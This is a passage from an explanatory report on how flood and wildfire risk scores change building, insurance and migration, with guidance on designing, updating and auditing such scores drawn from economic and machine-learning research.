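Ostriker and Russo estimate that the rules also add 25% to construction costs inside the zone. Because the same requirements apply across the whole zone, some builders elevate houses where the work costs more than the damage it prevents, while too many houses are still built in the most dangerous places. Once these costs are subtracted, the rules achieve at best about a tenth of the potential benefit of a charge matched to each house's expected damage.

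The rules have not stopped building in floodplains either. Florida added 398,000 homes there between 2001 and 2019, about 21% of its new housing, according to figures Fabian cites. Grist's *The US is finally curbing floodplain development, new research shows* (2024) reports that routine municipal practices now limit such building in most of the country, with two states as exceptions.

### Changing only the price of insurance

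Risk Rating 2.0 comes closer to isolating the effect of a risk estimate, because it changed federal flood premiums without changing building rules. Fabian compared areas where premiums changed substantially with areas where they did not. Where premiums rose, the rate of new building fell by 36% in North Carolina and 14% in Florida. Where premiums fell, building rose by 13% in Florida and didn't change in North Carolina. On average, a 10% higher premium reduced building by 3.2% in North Carolina and 1.1% in Florida.

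FEMA sets these premiums with catastrophe models, so in this case the output of a risk model did change where people built. But builders and buyers were responding to the cost of insurance as well as to information about risk, so a free score on a website might have a much weaker effect. Fabian's data end in 2023, about two years after the reform began, so some builders may only have postponed their projects. He also didn't measure flood damage, which depends on where the builders built instead.

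Higher premiums can also lead owners to replace old houses. When the federal programme began to phase out subsidies for older houses in 2013, Ge and colleagues found that owners of the affected houses became more likely to rebuild them, especially where the short-term flood risk was high. The new houses should flood less because they have to meet current standards, though the researchers didn't measure this. Some of the rebuilding may be specific to that reform, because rebuilding an old house had previously meant losing the subsidy.

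### How building changes the map

Development can also change the flood map. Ostriker and Russo (2025), in *The Shape of Regulation*, followed Florida's flood zones from the original maps to 2017. About 80% of the land kept the same status, but the zones' outlines became more irregular, as if people had cut holes and notches in them. This happened mostly in places with more development, where the original zones had been no more irregular than elsewhere.

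Ostriker and Russo found no relationship between changes in the outlines and First Street's estimates of flood risk. In Miami-Dade County, where they had detailed elevation surveys, they found no relationship with changes in ground height either. If the new outlines reflected real differences in danger, they should have changed most where the flood risk was distinctive or where owners had raised their land.

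A likely explanation is that owners ask FEMA to remove their land from the zone because being in it is costly, and built-up places have more such owners. But the evidence is only a correlation, and FEMA may also have had better data for those places. If petitions are the main cause, a designation can lead to its own removal without any change in the water or the houses. Later builders on that land could then put the floor lower.

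### Getting owners to protect homes from wildfire

Researchers have measured wildfire destruction directly. California tightened its building codes after a 1991 fire in the Oakland hills killed 25 people, and again in 2008. The codes now cover roofs, vents, windows, walls and decks. They apply where the state is responsible for firefighting, and in areas served by local fire departments where the local government has adopted the state's model-based map of very high hazard.

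*Mandated vs. Voluntary Adaptation to Natural Disasters* (Baylis and Boomhower, 2021) uses records of almost all US homes exposed to wildfire between 2000 and 2020, including those that survived. Baylis and Boomhower compared homes of different ages on the same street in the same fire. A California home built under the building codes in 2008 or later was about 16 percentage points less likely to burn down than one built in 1990, a 40% reduction. The improvement began with the first houses built after each change in the codes. It did not appear in parts of California without the codes or in the other western states they studied. The published version, *Mandated versus Voluntary Adaptation to Natural Disasters* (Baylis and Boomhower, 2026), also reports large effects on survival.

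The hazard map also reduces building. In *Permission to Build*, Ren (2025) compared land on either side of the boundaries of the very-high-hazard zones that California released in 2008. Development inside the zones was lower by 22% of the sample average. As in Florida, this result combines the effects of the hazard label and the rules attached to it.

#### Dependence on the neighbours

Baylis and Boomhower also measured how much a fire-resistant house protects the houses next to it. When a neighbouring house within 10 metres is built to the codes, a home's chance of burning down in a wildfire falls by about 2.5 percentage points, or 6%. The danger from an older neighbouring house disappears at 30 to 40 metres.

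These spillovers affect whether protection is worth its cost. Baylis and Boomhower estimate that building a new house to the codes costs an extra $15,660. For a house with no close neighbours, the work pays for itself if the yearly chance of a serious wildfire is at least 0.45%. The threshold falls to 0.39% with one close neighbour and 0.27% with four.

For a house with four close neighbours and a yearly chance of 0.35%, by the same calculation, the work prevents losses worth about $12,000 at the house itself and $8,000 at the neighbours' houses. The work is worth doing for the street as a whole, but an owner who considers only their own house will decide against it. Even a perfectly accurate score for that house would not change this decision, because it would not include the neighbours' $8,000. A building code avoids the problem by requiring everyone to do the work.

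#### Information and discounts

Information has a weaker record than building codes, though researchers have tested it less well. The other western states in Baylis and Boomhower's data had voluntary programmes such as Firewise USA, which encourages residents to clear vegetation and strengthen their homes. New houses there did not show the improvement seen in California. However, the study compared newer houses with older ones, so it could not detect the effect of a programme that helped both equally. Baylis and Boomhower estimate from inspections after recent Californian fires that about a third of owners take comparable measures voluntarily.

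Preparation may also fail in an extreme fire. *Pricing Wildfire Risk Is Not the Same as Reducing It* (Statter, 2026) reports that wind-driven fires in Spokane, Washington, damaged or destroyed nearly 1,000 buildings in a community that had been a leader in Firewise work. Statter works for a company that sells wildfire defences, so he has a commercial interest in arguing that clearing vegetation isn't enough. His account also can't show how many more buildings would have burned without the preparation.

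Insurance discounts give owners a more direct reason to protect their property. But Weill and Gourevitch's *Prospects and Challenges of Risk-Based Insurance Pricing for Disaster Adaptation* reports that only 14 states require insurers to offer discounts for specific protections, and that these discounts often don't cover the cost of doing the work and having it verified.

In California, it would be hard to make insurance discounts large enough to pay for a full retrofit. Baylis and Boomhower use an estimate of $62,760 for replacing the roof and outer walls of an existing house. At a 5% discount rate, an owner would need to save about $3,660 a year for 40 years to recover that, which is more than the average premium of about $2,400 in the study of California's insurers. The average expected fire loss in that study was $303 a year. Even if protection eliminated that loss and the insurer passed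 on the full saving, it would be worth only about $5,200 over 40 years at the same discount rate. That could pay for new vents and some brush clearing, but full retrofits make financial sense only where the danger is extreme.

Owners may recover some of the cost of wildfire protection when they sell. *Wildfire risk and home prices* estimates from Californian sales between 2013 and 2020 that buyers paid roughly $11,000 to $15,000 more for homes built under wildfire building codes. That premium is close to the extra cost of building a new house to the codes but far below the cost of a full retrofit.

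Most western states rely on such incentives because they don't have statewide rules. Only California, Colorado and Utah have statewide codes for both fire-resistant construction and cleared space around homes, according to Insurance Journal's *Report IDs Gaps in Wildfire-Resistant Construction Requirements Across Western States* (2026). Oregon repealed its requirements in 2025, along with the hazard map that determined where they applied.

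### Who leaves and who arrives

When a family sells a house because of its high score and another family moves in, the same number of people remain in danger. Exposure falls only if the house is removed or stays empty, or if fewer new homes are built nearby. The Redfin trial changed which homes people bid on, but it didn't show that anyone's old home was left empty.

*Inferring fine-grained migration patterns across the United States* (Agostini, Young and colleagues, 2025) combines commercial address records with census data to estimate yearly moves between small neighbourhoods from 2010 to 2019. It found sharp increases in departures after Californian wildfires, including the Camp fire of 2018. County figures had missed much of this movement because they leave out moves within a county, and more than half of all movers in the United States stay in the same county. These people left after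 a fire, and many had lost their homes, so their moves aren't evidence of how people respond to a risk score.

Rising insurance costs have also caused limited migration, according to Weill and Gourevitch. Jobs, friends and a shortage of other housing keep many people where they are.

First Street's *Property Prices in Peril* (2025) projects that about 55 million Americans will move within the country by 2055 because of climate risk. First Street sells risk data to businesses, so it benefits if clients believe that climate risk will cause many people to move and greatly affect property values. The projection may still be right, but it depends on assumptions about how people will respond over 30 years, which nobody can check yet. It also doesn't separate moves caused by risk scores from moves caused by floods, fires or insurance bills.

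The evidence is better on who moves in when prices fall. The comparison of flood labels found that buyers of homes labelled "extreme" in listings had lower incomes than buyers of homes labelled "severe". Weill and Gourevitch say that poorer households often live in hazardous places because they can't afford safer ones.

It is less clear who leaves, because the study of flood labels tracked only buyers. Richer owners can more easily afford to move and to accept a lower price. Owners who owe more on their mortgage than their house is now worth may be unable to sell. A high score could therefore plausibly cause poorer residents to gradually replace richer ones, but showing this would require tracking both buyers and sellers.

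### How a high score could increase the danger

A high risk score could be self-fulfilling if it led a place's residents or government to spend less on protection, making the place more dangerous. Researchers have measured parts of this process but have not traced it from a score to greater damage.

**It is plausible but unproven that risk scores reduce upkeep.** Owners who expect a lower sale price have less reason to replace a roof, because they will recover less of the cost. The closest evidence comes from a flood-zone rule that requires owners who substantially renovate a low-lying house to raise it as well. A Florida developer told Ostriker and Russo that owners either pay to raise a house when they don't want to or spread the work over several years to avoid the rule.

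A fall in price can make that rule apply to less expensive repairs, because the threshold is half of the building's market value. For a building worth $200,000, repairs costing $100,000 trigger it. If the value falls to $160,000, repairs costing $80,000 are enough. After a flood, owners who can afford to raise the house will end up with a safer one, but those who can't may leave it damaged.

**Research has shown that hazard designation shrinks the tax base, but not how that affects protection.** In Ren's sample, designation as a very-high-hazard zone lowered taxable property value by 32% of the average. Ren extrapolates this to a loss of about $26 million a year in property tax across all such zones under local fire departments. That is about 0.04% of the $62.1 billion that California collected in property tax in 2016–17, although a small hillside town could lose a much larger share of its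 budget. Some of the loss comes from houses that were never built and so need no protection.

There is no evidence yet that towns respond by cutting drainage or fire services, or that damage then rises. For wildfire, local budgets matter less than they might seem to because other public agencies do much of the firefighting. Baylis and Boomhower's *Moral Hazard, Wildfires, and the Economic Incidence of Natural Disasters* estimates that public spending on wildfire protection in the western United States can be worth more than 20% of a home's value.

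**Evidence is lacking on vacant land, which could raise or lower the danger.** An abandoned lot can fill with brush and carry fire to the next house, but it no longer contains a building that could burn. Since an older house within 10 metres raises a home's chance of burning down by 2 or 3 percentage points, removing one could make the neighbours safer if somebody keeps the lot clear. In a flood, an empty lot has little to damage and may absorb some of the water. Much would depend on who owned the land and whether they maintained it.

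Researchers have shown a loss of insurance but not an increase in physical damage. Households dropped federal flood cover after Risk Rating 2.0, especially in poorer places. Ge and colleagues found that the 2013 reform also reduced the share of buyers who took out mortgages, and buyers without a mortgage have no lender requiring them to insure the house. Weill and Gourevitch report that too little insurance slows recovery after a disaster and harms the local economy.

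A house with a broken roof or weakened walls will probably suffer more damage in the next storm, so uninsured owners' losses may grow from one disaster to the next. However, Ge and colleagues suggest that bearing more of the risk may also encourage owners to rebuild to a safer standard. That would require money, which households that dropped their insurance are less likely to have.

### Building drawn in by apparent safety

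A low risk score can increase future losses by encouraging construction. The most direct evidence is the 13% rise in building where Florida's flood premiums fell. The extra building isn't necessarily a mistake, since FEMA's new system may have been right to rate those places as safer. But each new house adds to exposure, and if the lower rating is wrong, the error affects more people than it did when FEMA made it.

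Low insurance prices can have the same effect as a low score. Ospital (2026), in *Housing Supply, Property Insurance, and Exposure to Wildfire Risk*, notes that about half of the new homes in the United States over the past two decades were built in areas at risk from natural hazards. The paper's model of the San Diego area suggests that insurance rules keep wildfire premiums 10.5% below the expected cost and that land-use rules limit building in safer places. A high score can do little to move construction to safer land if local rules prevent building there.

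Local governments may have reasons to prefer a low rating. New houses bring in property tax, and California's fire zones affected building more where local governments relied more on that tax. Ren takes this to mean that these governments would otherwise have allowed too much building. When the state recommended its first maps of very high hazard in 1998, only 99 of the 209 cities with such zones adopted them. For the 2008 maps, 173 of 188 cities adopted them or believed they had.

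A levee can attract building even when the new, lower risk score is correct. Suppose 100 houses each have a 1% yearly chance of a flood that would cause $100,000 of damage. Their total expected loss is $100,000 a year. A levee reduces the chance to 0.2% and the expected loss to $20,000. If builders then add 400 similar houses behind it, the expected loss returns to $100,000 a year, and a flood that gets past the levee causes $50 million of damage instead of $10 million.

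Fewer houses than that may be enough, because FEMA can remove land from the Special Flood Hazard Area once a levee meets its standards. Federal rules then no longer require builders there to elevate new houses. If a flood would do $200,000 of damage to each new house, 200 of them would bring the expected loss back to its level before the levee.

How many houses people build behind a levee depends on the demand for land there. Ren cites the economist Allan Hsiao, who studied a proposed sea wall in Jakarta and found that it would encourage new building on the coast and cause substantial losses. Once people had built there, the government would find it harder to stop defending the shore.

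## Designing a score that people will react to

How much people's reactions can reduce a score's accuracy depends largely on what its designer chose to predict. The 400 new houses behind the levee brought the neighbourhood's expected flood loss back to its old level, so a score for total loss set when the levee opened is now too low by a factor of five. Because the new houses did not change any one house's chance of flooding, a score for that chance is as accurate as it was before they were built.

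### What to predict

The imaginary creek house, whose two possible floods have a combined rate of 1.2% a year, shows how much the choice of target matters. Suppose the owner sees a high score and either raises the floor from one foot to three or drops a flood insurance policy with a $10,000 deductible. The table gives the correct figure for four possible targets in each case.

| Target | Before the owner reacts | Owner raises the floor | Owner drops insurance |
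|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard: yearly rate of floods at the house | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Expected yearly damage to the house as it stands | $720 | $120 | $720 |
| Expected yearly damage if the owner does nothing | $720 | $720 | $720 |
| Expected yearly insured loss | $600 | $100 | $0 |

Hazard scores suit rules that have to last. California's official fire maps rate the fire behaviour to expect over 30 to 50 years, and they leave out fire-resistant construction, recent fires and brush clearing, as CAL FIRE's *Fire Hazard Severity Zones* explains. This suits a building code because a house stands for decades and cleared brush grows back. The state's insurance department expects the wildlands where the 2025 Los Angeles fires started to return to a critical fuel load within 10 years. If the state had lowered the hazard rating there after the fires, its map would soon have been out of date. But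 a buyer can't learn from a hazard score how the house itself would fare in a fire.

Buyers and insurers usually want to know the expected damage to the house as it stands. To estimate that, a modeller needs facts about the building, including its foundation, any basement and the height of its first floor, according to Howard Botts of the property data company Cotality (quoted in a Bloomberg story, via FlowingData). The estimate also goes out of date whenever an owner does work on the house.

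An owner deciding whether to do that work also needs to know the damage if nothing is done, because the work saves the difference between the two figures, which is $600 a year for the creek house. Publishing both would also avoid the problem in the retraining example, where owners could mistake the losses of a protected neighbourhood for the danger of doing nothing. But the do-nothing figure is harder to check, because once most owners have protected their homes, few unprotected ones remain to compare it with.

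Insurers need to predict insured losses to set prices, but insured losses are a poor target for a public score. As the table shows, they fall to zero when the owner drops the policy, even though the house floods just as badly.

Future sale price is the hardest target to defend. In Brisbane, prices of at-risk homes fell by 2.5% after the city council put flood reports for individual properties online in 2008, according to *Improving understanding of flood risk*. Those reports covered only flooding. A published forecast of falling prices would probably affect prices at least as much, and the fall it helped to cause would make the forecast look accurate.

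Whichever target the designer picks, the page should show it beside the number, along with the behaviour assumed in the calculation. For the creek house, the text might read: "Expected flood damage is $720 a year with the floor at one foot and $120 with the floor at three feet, assuming no new levees or drains."

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a mathematical argument for forecasts of this kind. In its example, officials impose social distancing if the forecast chance of a large Covid-19 outbreak is above 50%, and distancing always prevents the outbreak, which would otherwise happen. As with the county's cut-off for clearing brush, no single forecast can come true. But a forecaster who predicts an outbreak without distancing and no outbreak with it will be right whatever the officials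 do.

A conditional forecast works only if publishing it affects the outcome solely through the behaviour it names. A wildfire score can easily break that condition, for example by also prompting the neighbours to replace their roofs. A forecast that mentions only the owner's roof will then overstate the danger, so it should state an assumption about the neighbours too. Boeken and colleagues also prove that the usual accuracy measures can fail to reward a correct conditional forecast, so a client who pays a modeller according to such a measure may still get a wrong forecast.

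### Which inputs to use

Computer scientists who study how people respond to scoring rules call an input causal if changing it changes the true outcome, and a proxy if it only tends to accompany the outcome. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, illustrates the difference with credit scores. Paying off debts counts as improvement because it makes a borrower more creditworthy, while opening more credit card accounts to raise the score counts as gaming because it does not.

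The inputs to a flood or wildfire score differ in the same way.

| Input | What the owner can do | Effect on future damage |
|---|---|---|
| Vents, roof and outer walls | Replace them with fire-resistant ones | Lowers it |
| Height of the lowest floor | Raise the house | Lowers it |
| Plants within five feet of the walls | Clear them | Lowers it until they grow back |
| Brush in an aerial photograph | Clear it before the photograph, then let it grow | Lowers it only briefly |
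| Federal flood zone | Ask FEMA to take the building out of the zone | None, unless the owner also raises the ground |
| Year built | Nothing | None |
| Distance to the next house | Almost nothing | None |

The year a house was built can help predict whether it will survive a fire and still be a bad basis for a score. Zamanialaei, San Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Fire risk to structures in California's Wildland-Urban Interface*, used machine learning and simulated flames and embers to study about 47,000 buildings in five Californian fires. Their model predicted with 82% accuracy which buildings survived. The distance between buildings mattered most to its predictions, followed by the material of the outer walls and the year of construction. They warn against judging a house by its age, because year built is a proxy for roofs, vents, windows and surroundings. A score based only on age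 would not change if the owner of a 1970s house fitted a new roof and vents.

Designers who want an accurate score have good reason to include the distance to the next house, even though the owner can't change it. It is probably best to show fixed and changeable inputs separately, so that owners can see how much of the score they can control.

Zamanialaei and colleagues also used their model to project how many of the buildings would survive with different kinds of protection. With fire-resistant materials alone, 25% would survive. Also clearing the first five feet around each building would raise that to 40%, and clearing the first 30 feet would raise it to 48%. These projections leave out firefighting. They also rely partly on estimates, because inspectors had recorded roofs, vents and walls for only about 19,000 of the buildings, and the distance to vegetation was known for only about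 3,500.

#### Predictors and causes

A building feature can help a model predict damage even if changing that feature would do little to prevent it. In *Explaining building damage from wildfires in California*, Bar, Li and Banerjee (2026) fitted machine-learning models to more than 100,000 damage inspections. Their full model classified 88% of buildings correctly, but only 82.9% without a rating of each building's flammability. That rating was the most useful predictor, yet their separate estimate of its causal effect was close to zero. Baylis and Boomhower's comparison of houses on the same street in the same fire is better evidence that construction matters. Still, the gap between the rating's predictive value and its estimated effect is a good reason not to treat a model's best predictors as a list of repairs.

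*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) assumes that people who change their inputs get the outcomes typical of those who already had such inputs. That assumption would be risky for outer walls, because houses with fire-resistant walls often have newer roofs and vents too. An old house that gets only new walls may do worse in a fire than those houses did.

Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* that a rule based only on causal inputs can sometimes end up making no mistakes. The rule sets a demanding standard, and people who fall short improve until they meet it, at which point their outcome is certain. The proof requires that hidden factors stop mattering once the inputs are good enough, and that people are able to improve that much.

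Wildfire doesn't meet the first requirement, because about half the buildings in the Californian projection still burn after all the work is done. In such cases, Góis and colleagues find that leaving out proxies makes a rule less accurate on today's data but limits its error when people react. They tested their results only on invented data, and Podimata notes that the field has yet to find a concrete area in which to apply its theory.

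#### Rewarding real work

*Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) reports an earlier finding that a rule can encourage improvement only if some way of improving costs less than every way of gaming. A designer can therefore make real work cheaper or make it harder to fake. The Wildfire Prepared Home programme, run by the insurance industry's research institute, IBHS, takes the second approach. An outside inspector has to verify the work, and the designation lasts three years, so an owner can't clear the brush once and keep the credit indefinitely.

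According to the California Department of Insurance's *Landmark study shows rebuilding Los Angeles to wildfire safety standards could slash* (2026), rebuilding the areas burned in 2025 to the programme's Base standard would cut average annual losses by 31% compared with the homes that stood there before, and the stricter Plus standard would cut them by 35%. Both figures are projections from Moody's catastrophe model and leave out the benefit of less fire spreading between houses. For a new $500,000 home, Base adds $9,000 to the cost and Plus adds $15,000, according to a briefing from the California Department of Insurance (2026). In the model, the additional $6,000 for Plus therefore reduces losses by only four more percentage points, though the benefit may be larger where houses are close together.

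If the score ignores such work, the owner gets little of this benefit. Suppose a house has an expected fire loss of $1,000 a year and its insurer charges that amount. Meeting the Base standard would lower the expected loss by $310 a year. If the score counts the work, the insurer can take $310 off the annual premium, which is worth $6,200 at a 5% discount rate if the reduction lasts forever. Otherwise, the premium stays at $1,000 and the insurer keeps the $310. The insurer may even stop covering the house because its score is too high.

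The $6,200 is still less than the $9,000 cost, so credit in the score won't pay for the work by itself at this level of danger. The expected loss would have to be about $1,450 a year for the credit to cover the cost. But owners also care about their safety and about losses their insurance doesn't cover, so the discount might be enough to persuade some of them. California already requires insurers to account for wildfire protection in their prices.

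A score that rewards protective work on a house favours owners who can pay for that work. Podimata describes models in which making a rule harder to game puts most of the burden on disadvantaged groups. In one of them, a subsidy meant to help those groups could leave everyone worse off. Those results concern gaming, where the effort is wasted. A grant for vents is easier to justify because the house at least ends up with better vents.

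Owners also need to know which inputs affect their score. Designers have a reason to keep an input secret if it is only a proxy for risk, but they want people to act on inputs that cause the risk. In 2026, Washington State's insurance commissioner proposed a bill that would make insurers explain their wildfire scores and how to improve them, according to the office's *Wildfire risk score transparency*.

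### A cut-off or a scale

A house with a 0.9% chance of flooding each year has a 24% chance of at least one flood over 30 years, and a house with a 1.1% yearly chance has a 28% chance. If a flood costs $66,000, the average federal flood insurance claim from 2016 to 2022, their expected losses differ by $132 a year. But with a cutoff at 1%, the insurance requirement and the building rules apply only to the second house.

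Cut-offs make it clear when the law requires a builder to raise a floor, and people respond to them. Weill (2023), in *Flood Risk Mapping and the Distributional Impacts of Climate Information*, matched the flood maps that FEMA updated over 15 years to records of 60 million insurance policies. About one household bought flood insurance for every five homes that a new map moved into the high-risk zone, and about one dropped it for every five moved out. He found no effect where FEMA only digitized an existing map.

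The insurance requirement explains some of this response. But households just outside an enlarged zone also bought more insurance without being required to, so the line seems to have changed what people believed.

A line between high and low risk can mislead people on the low-risk side. Mulder's *Mismeasuring Risk* examines high-risk homes that outdated elevation data and models had wrongly classed as low-risk. Their owners underestimated the danger, did less to protect the homes and bought less insurance, even though it was much cheaper for them. Historically, at least 40% of federal flood claims have come from outside the 1% zone, according to PreventionWeb's *Not all flood maps are created equal*.

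#### Pressure on the line

A line also gives people near it a strong reason to get it moved, which may be why Florida's flood zones became more irregular in built-up places. Ostriker and Russo measured the irregularity by dividing the area of each piece of a zone by the area inside a rubber band stretched around it. A solid square scores 1, and cutting a two-by-two hole out of a ten-by-ten square lowers its score to 0.96.

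By 2017, this measure was 0.3 standard deviations lower in heavily developed areas (the 90th percentile) than in sparsely developed ones (the 10th). Where zones became one standard deviation more irregular from 2010 to 2017, flood premiums also fell by 2% to 3%, or about $18 a year on $250,000 of cover. That figure averages all policyholders in a place, so an owner whose house left the zone could have saved far more. The share of homes with insurance didn't change.

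New buildings can also change how water flows, so owners' requests may not explain all of this. But the political scientist Sarah Pralle says her research shows that FEMA approves about 90% of requests to amend its maps (Foley, Keller and Mustian, 2025, *Camp Mystic appealed to remove buildings from FEMA's 100-year flood map*).

Amendments to the flood map took 15 buildings at a camp beside the Guadalupe River in Texas out of the flood zone in 2013, and 15 more in 2019 and 2020. By the camp's own calculations, some were within two feet of the floodplain, so a building can be outside the zone with very little margin. A flood in July 2025 killed at least 27 campers and counsellors. It was far larger than a flood with a 1% chance of happening in any year, and other camp buildings had stayed in the zone, so we can't conclude from this case that the amendments led to deaths.

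On a continuous scale, lowering a house's estimated risk from 1.1% to 0.9% would improve its score only slightly. Some pressure to lower scores would remain, because every owner would have a small reason to ask, but nobody would have a very large one.

Users can still turn a scale back into a cut-off. *Do you know your home's wildfire risk score*, an older United Policyholders article, describes how California insurers used FireLine, a commercial wildfire score. Bamboo refused homes with a score of 2 or higher, an agent said, while Mercury refused only those above 12. Labels can have a similar effect, as "extreme" did on First Street's 10-point scale.

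Podimata reports that adding a level to a score can reduce the total improvement, even though it gives owners who can't reach the top level a lower one to aim for. Some people who would have gone for the Plus standard may settle for Base once it exists.

Designers can also use different zones for different purposes. FEMA's Technical Mapping Advisory Council (TMAC) has recommended basing the zone for the insurance requirement on present conditions and the zone for building rules on future ones, according to ASFPM's *TMAC Recommends Big Changes for How Special Flood Hazard Area is Defined*. According to TMAC's *Public Meeting Summary*, only 13% of written comments in a survey the council discussed in 2020 opposed moving from an in-or-out zone to graduated risk. But the respondents use or produce flood data, and homeowners may feel differently.

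California's cities and counties can raise the hazard level on the state's fire maps but can't lower it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Do you live in a wildfire hazard zone* (2025). This stops a council from shrinking a zone to attract builders, but it also means that only the state can correct a rating that is too high.

For most purposes, risk information and prices should follow a graded scale, with a cutoff only where a law needs one. Premiums should then change gradually across the cutoff, so that there is less to gain from crossing it.

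### How to show uncertainty

Buyers can't tell from a single number how far off it might be. Suppose a modeller estimates a house's yearly chance of flooding at 0.7%, with an upper 95% limit of 1.3%. FEMA uses the mean estimate to map its 1% flood zone, so this house is outside the zone. TMAC has recommended using the upper 95% limit instead, which would put the house inside.

The recommendation would protect more people who don't know they are in danger. It would also require many owners to insure homes whose true annual chance of flooding is below 1%, and their costs would be highest where FEMA's data are worst. Either rule would leave some people worse off because the risk is uncertain. A designer who shows the range of estimates lets owners and insurers see how uncertain it is.

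In the American Banker opinion piece *Property-level climate risk scores are unreliable and harmful*, the director of a university risk centre argues that scores for single homes need, at the very least, confidence measures and a large disclaimer. He points out that some models use grid cells 90 kilometres or 200 metres wide. First Street's flood model uses three-metre cells, so that criticism doesn't apply to it, though small cells don't guarantee accuracy. His other point, which applies to any model, is that a mistaken score does more damage to the wealth of Black and Latino households, because home equity makes up 60% and 58% of their net worth respectively, compared with 43% for white households.

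Wildfire models can be much less accurate in places they weren't trained on. When Bar and colleagues tested their full model on whole areas left out of its training, its accuracy fell from 88% to an average of 68% and varied widely between areas. Guessing "destroyed" every time would have been right for 54% of the buildings in their records. A designer with results like these has little basis for giving two neighbouring houses different scores.

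A neighbourhood score is less misleading in that case, but it doesn't show the work individual owners have done. A designer can avoid this problem by publishing the neighbourhood's hazard as a range and listing each house's features separately. An inspector can check a roof far more reliably than a modeller can predict the path of a fire. Flood scores need finer detail because a few feet of height can determine whether a house floods. An owner should therefore be able to replace the modeller's estimate of floor height with a surveyor's measurement.

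Little is known about how buyers would read a range. The Redfin trial showed people a single score, and the price studies tested zones, labels or disclosure forms. Some buyers may look only at the worst figure, while others may ignore the score if the range is wide. TMAC's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) has communicating uncertainty as one of its three subjects, but a property website could learn more by showing the range to a random half of its users.

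### When and how to update

A score's inputs change at different speeds, so it makes little sense to update them all on one timetable. ZestyAI's *Nearly $1 Trillion in California Homes Labeled "Low Risk"* reports that among homes with a high hazard score, 41.3% became less likely to burn down between 2022 and 2025 because of visible protection, while the surrounding hazard rose for 34.2%. ZestyAI sells scores that track such changes, so it has an interest in finding many. Still, it seems reasonable to update a house's features whenever an owner proves that work was done, vegetation every year or so, and simulated hazard when the modeller has better data.

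A newer map isn't always better. Weill found that FEMA's updates moved about 1 million properties into the high-risk zone and 2.4 million out. Judged against First Street's model, the new maps wrongly left 5 million properties out of that zone, mostly in neighbourhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents. He estimates the updates reduced the number of flood policies by about 100,000. Part of the reason is that the new maps still left out flooding from heavy rain. Before releasing an update, a designer should therefore check which homes it moves and why.

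If the modeller refits the score to losses, changing it by large amounts can make it swing back and forth. In the retraining example with ε = −1.2, the score alternated between 1 and 0. If the insurer instead moves the score only halfway towards the latest loss each year, it goes from 1 to 0.5, 0.45 and 0.455, and stays close to that value.

But the same rule would be unfair to the owner of the creek house. After the owner raised the floor, the expected damage shown would fall from $720 to only $420 in the first year, when the correct figure is $120. Slowing changes to a hazard score would also hide new dangers from buyers. Designers should use gradual changes only for models that learn from losses, and should show the full effect of verified work and new hazard estimates immediately. An insurer can still phase in the price, as FEMA does with its 18% yearly cap.

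Owners need some notice before a new score affects them. In California, local governments must make new fire maps available for review and comment within 30 days and adopt them within 120 days, according to a summary by Cal Cities, the association of the state's cities. The Los Angeles Times reports that the local rules typically take effect about 30 days after that. This gives owners up to about five months, which is enough time to clear brush, fit vents or dispute a mistake, but not to raise a house. A builder may also have time to rush through a permit under the old rules.

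Finally, the publisher should store every score it has shown. Weill explains in an appendix that FEMA's public list of flood maps gives only the dates of each community's first and current maps, so researchers can't use it to trace the updates in between. He needed four freedom-of-information requests and several meetings with current and former officials to assemble the full set. A useful record would include the score, its range, the date, the model version, the inputs and the assumed behaviour. Because a score can change what people do only if someone sees it, a website should also record when it displayed the score.

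### Checklist for designers

- Choose one target and state it beside the number, with the behaviour it assumes of the owner, the neighbours and the local government.
- Avoid predicting sale prices in a public score.
- Prefer inputs that affect damage, and show owners which ones they can change.
- Give credit for verified work, with an expiry date if the work doesn't last.
- Use a scale unless a law needs a line, and keep prices from jumping at the line.
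- Show a range, and score the neighbourhood where the evidence can't separate the houses.
- Check who moves up or down before each update, and give owners notice.
- Keep every score, with its date, version and inputs.

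## Auditing a score that has changed its own outcomes

An ordinary accuracy check compares a model's predictions with what happened. If people acted on the predictions, it can fail a sound score or pass a harmful one. An auditor should therefore check the inputs first, then compare the score with other models' scores, then compare it with real floods and fires, and finally estimate how much the score itself changed the losses. The early checks take little effort and catch errors that would spoil the later checks.

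### Checking the inputs

The most basic input is the home's location. GARP's *A Risk Professional's Guide to Physical Risk Assessments* (2025) tested 13 companies that sell climate risk estimates, including First Street. GARP, a professional association for risk managers, did the work for the Climate Financial Risk Forum, an industry group that UK regulators convene. Ten companies tried to locate 20 properties from addresses of varying completeness. For a well-known store in Boston, one company gave coordinates on a similarly named road in Atlanta, 1,507 km from the median answer. The companies' answers varied even with a full address. A small location error can matter a great deal for flooding, though it matters little for heat.

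The researchers accidentally left the minus sign off one longitude, which moved a Scottish property into the North Sea. Some companies asked about it, some used the address instead, some returned nothing and some reported hazards for the point in the North Sea. An auditor could plant a few errors like this to see which ones a company catches.

Zeros need checking too. For a property in Hong Kong, estimates of days above 35°C ranged from 0 to 192. The company that gave the zero had classed the property as not exposed to heat, which isn't the same as predicting no days above 35°C.

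The auditor should then visit a random sample of homes and compare their floor heights, roofs and vents with the model's records. Changing one input at a time also helps. For example, raising the imaginary creek house's floor from one foot to three should reduce the damage estimate from $720 to $120 a year and leave the hazard score unchanged.

### Comparing models

In its main test, GARP gave the 13 companies the same 100 properties in the UK, mainland Europe, the United States and Asia. It asked how deep a flood with a 1-in-200 yearly chance would be in 2030, and what share of each property's value it would destroy. Some properties were highly exposed according to one company and not exposed at all according to another. For eight companies' damage estimates, the correlation between pairs ranged from 0.2 to 0.9, where 1 would mean that two sets of estimates rise and fall exactly together.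 (Even a correlation of 1 would allow one company to predict twice as much damage as the other everywhere.)

The companies had assumed different amounts of global warming, but this didn't seem to explain their disagreements about flooding. GARP couldn't compare the wildfire estimates because the companies measured different things, such as fire weather, burn probability and flame length. It calls its results "indicative, rather than definitive", partly because the companies answered a one-off questionnaire without the discussion they would have with a client.

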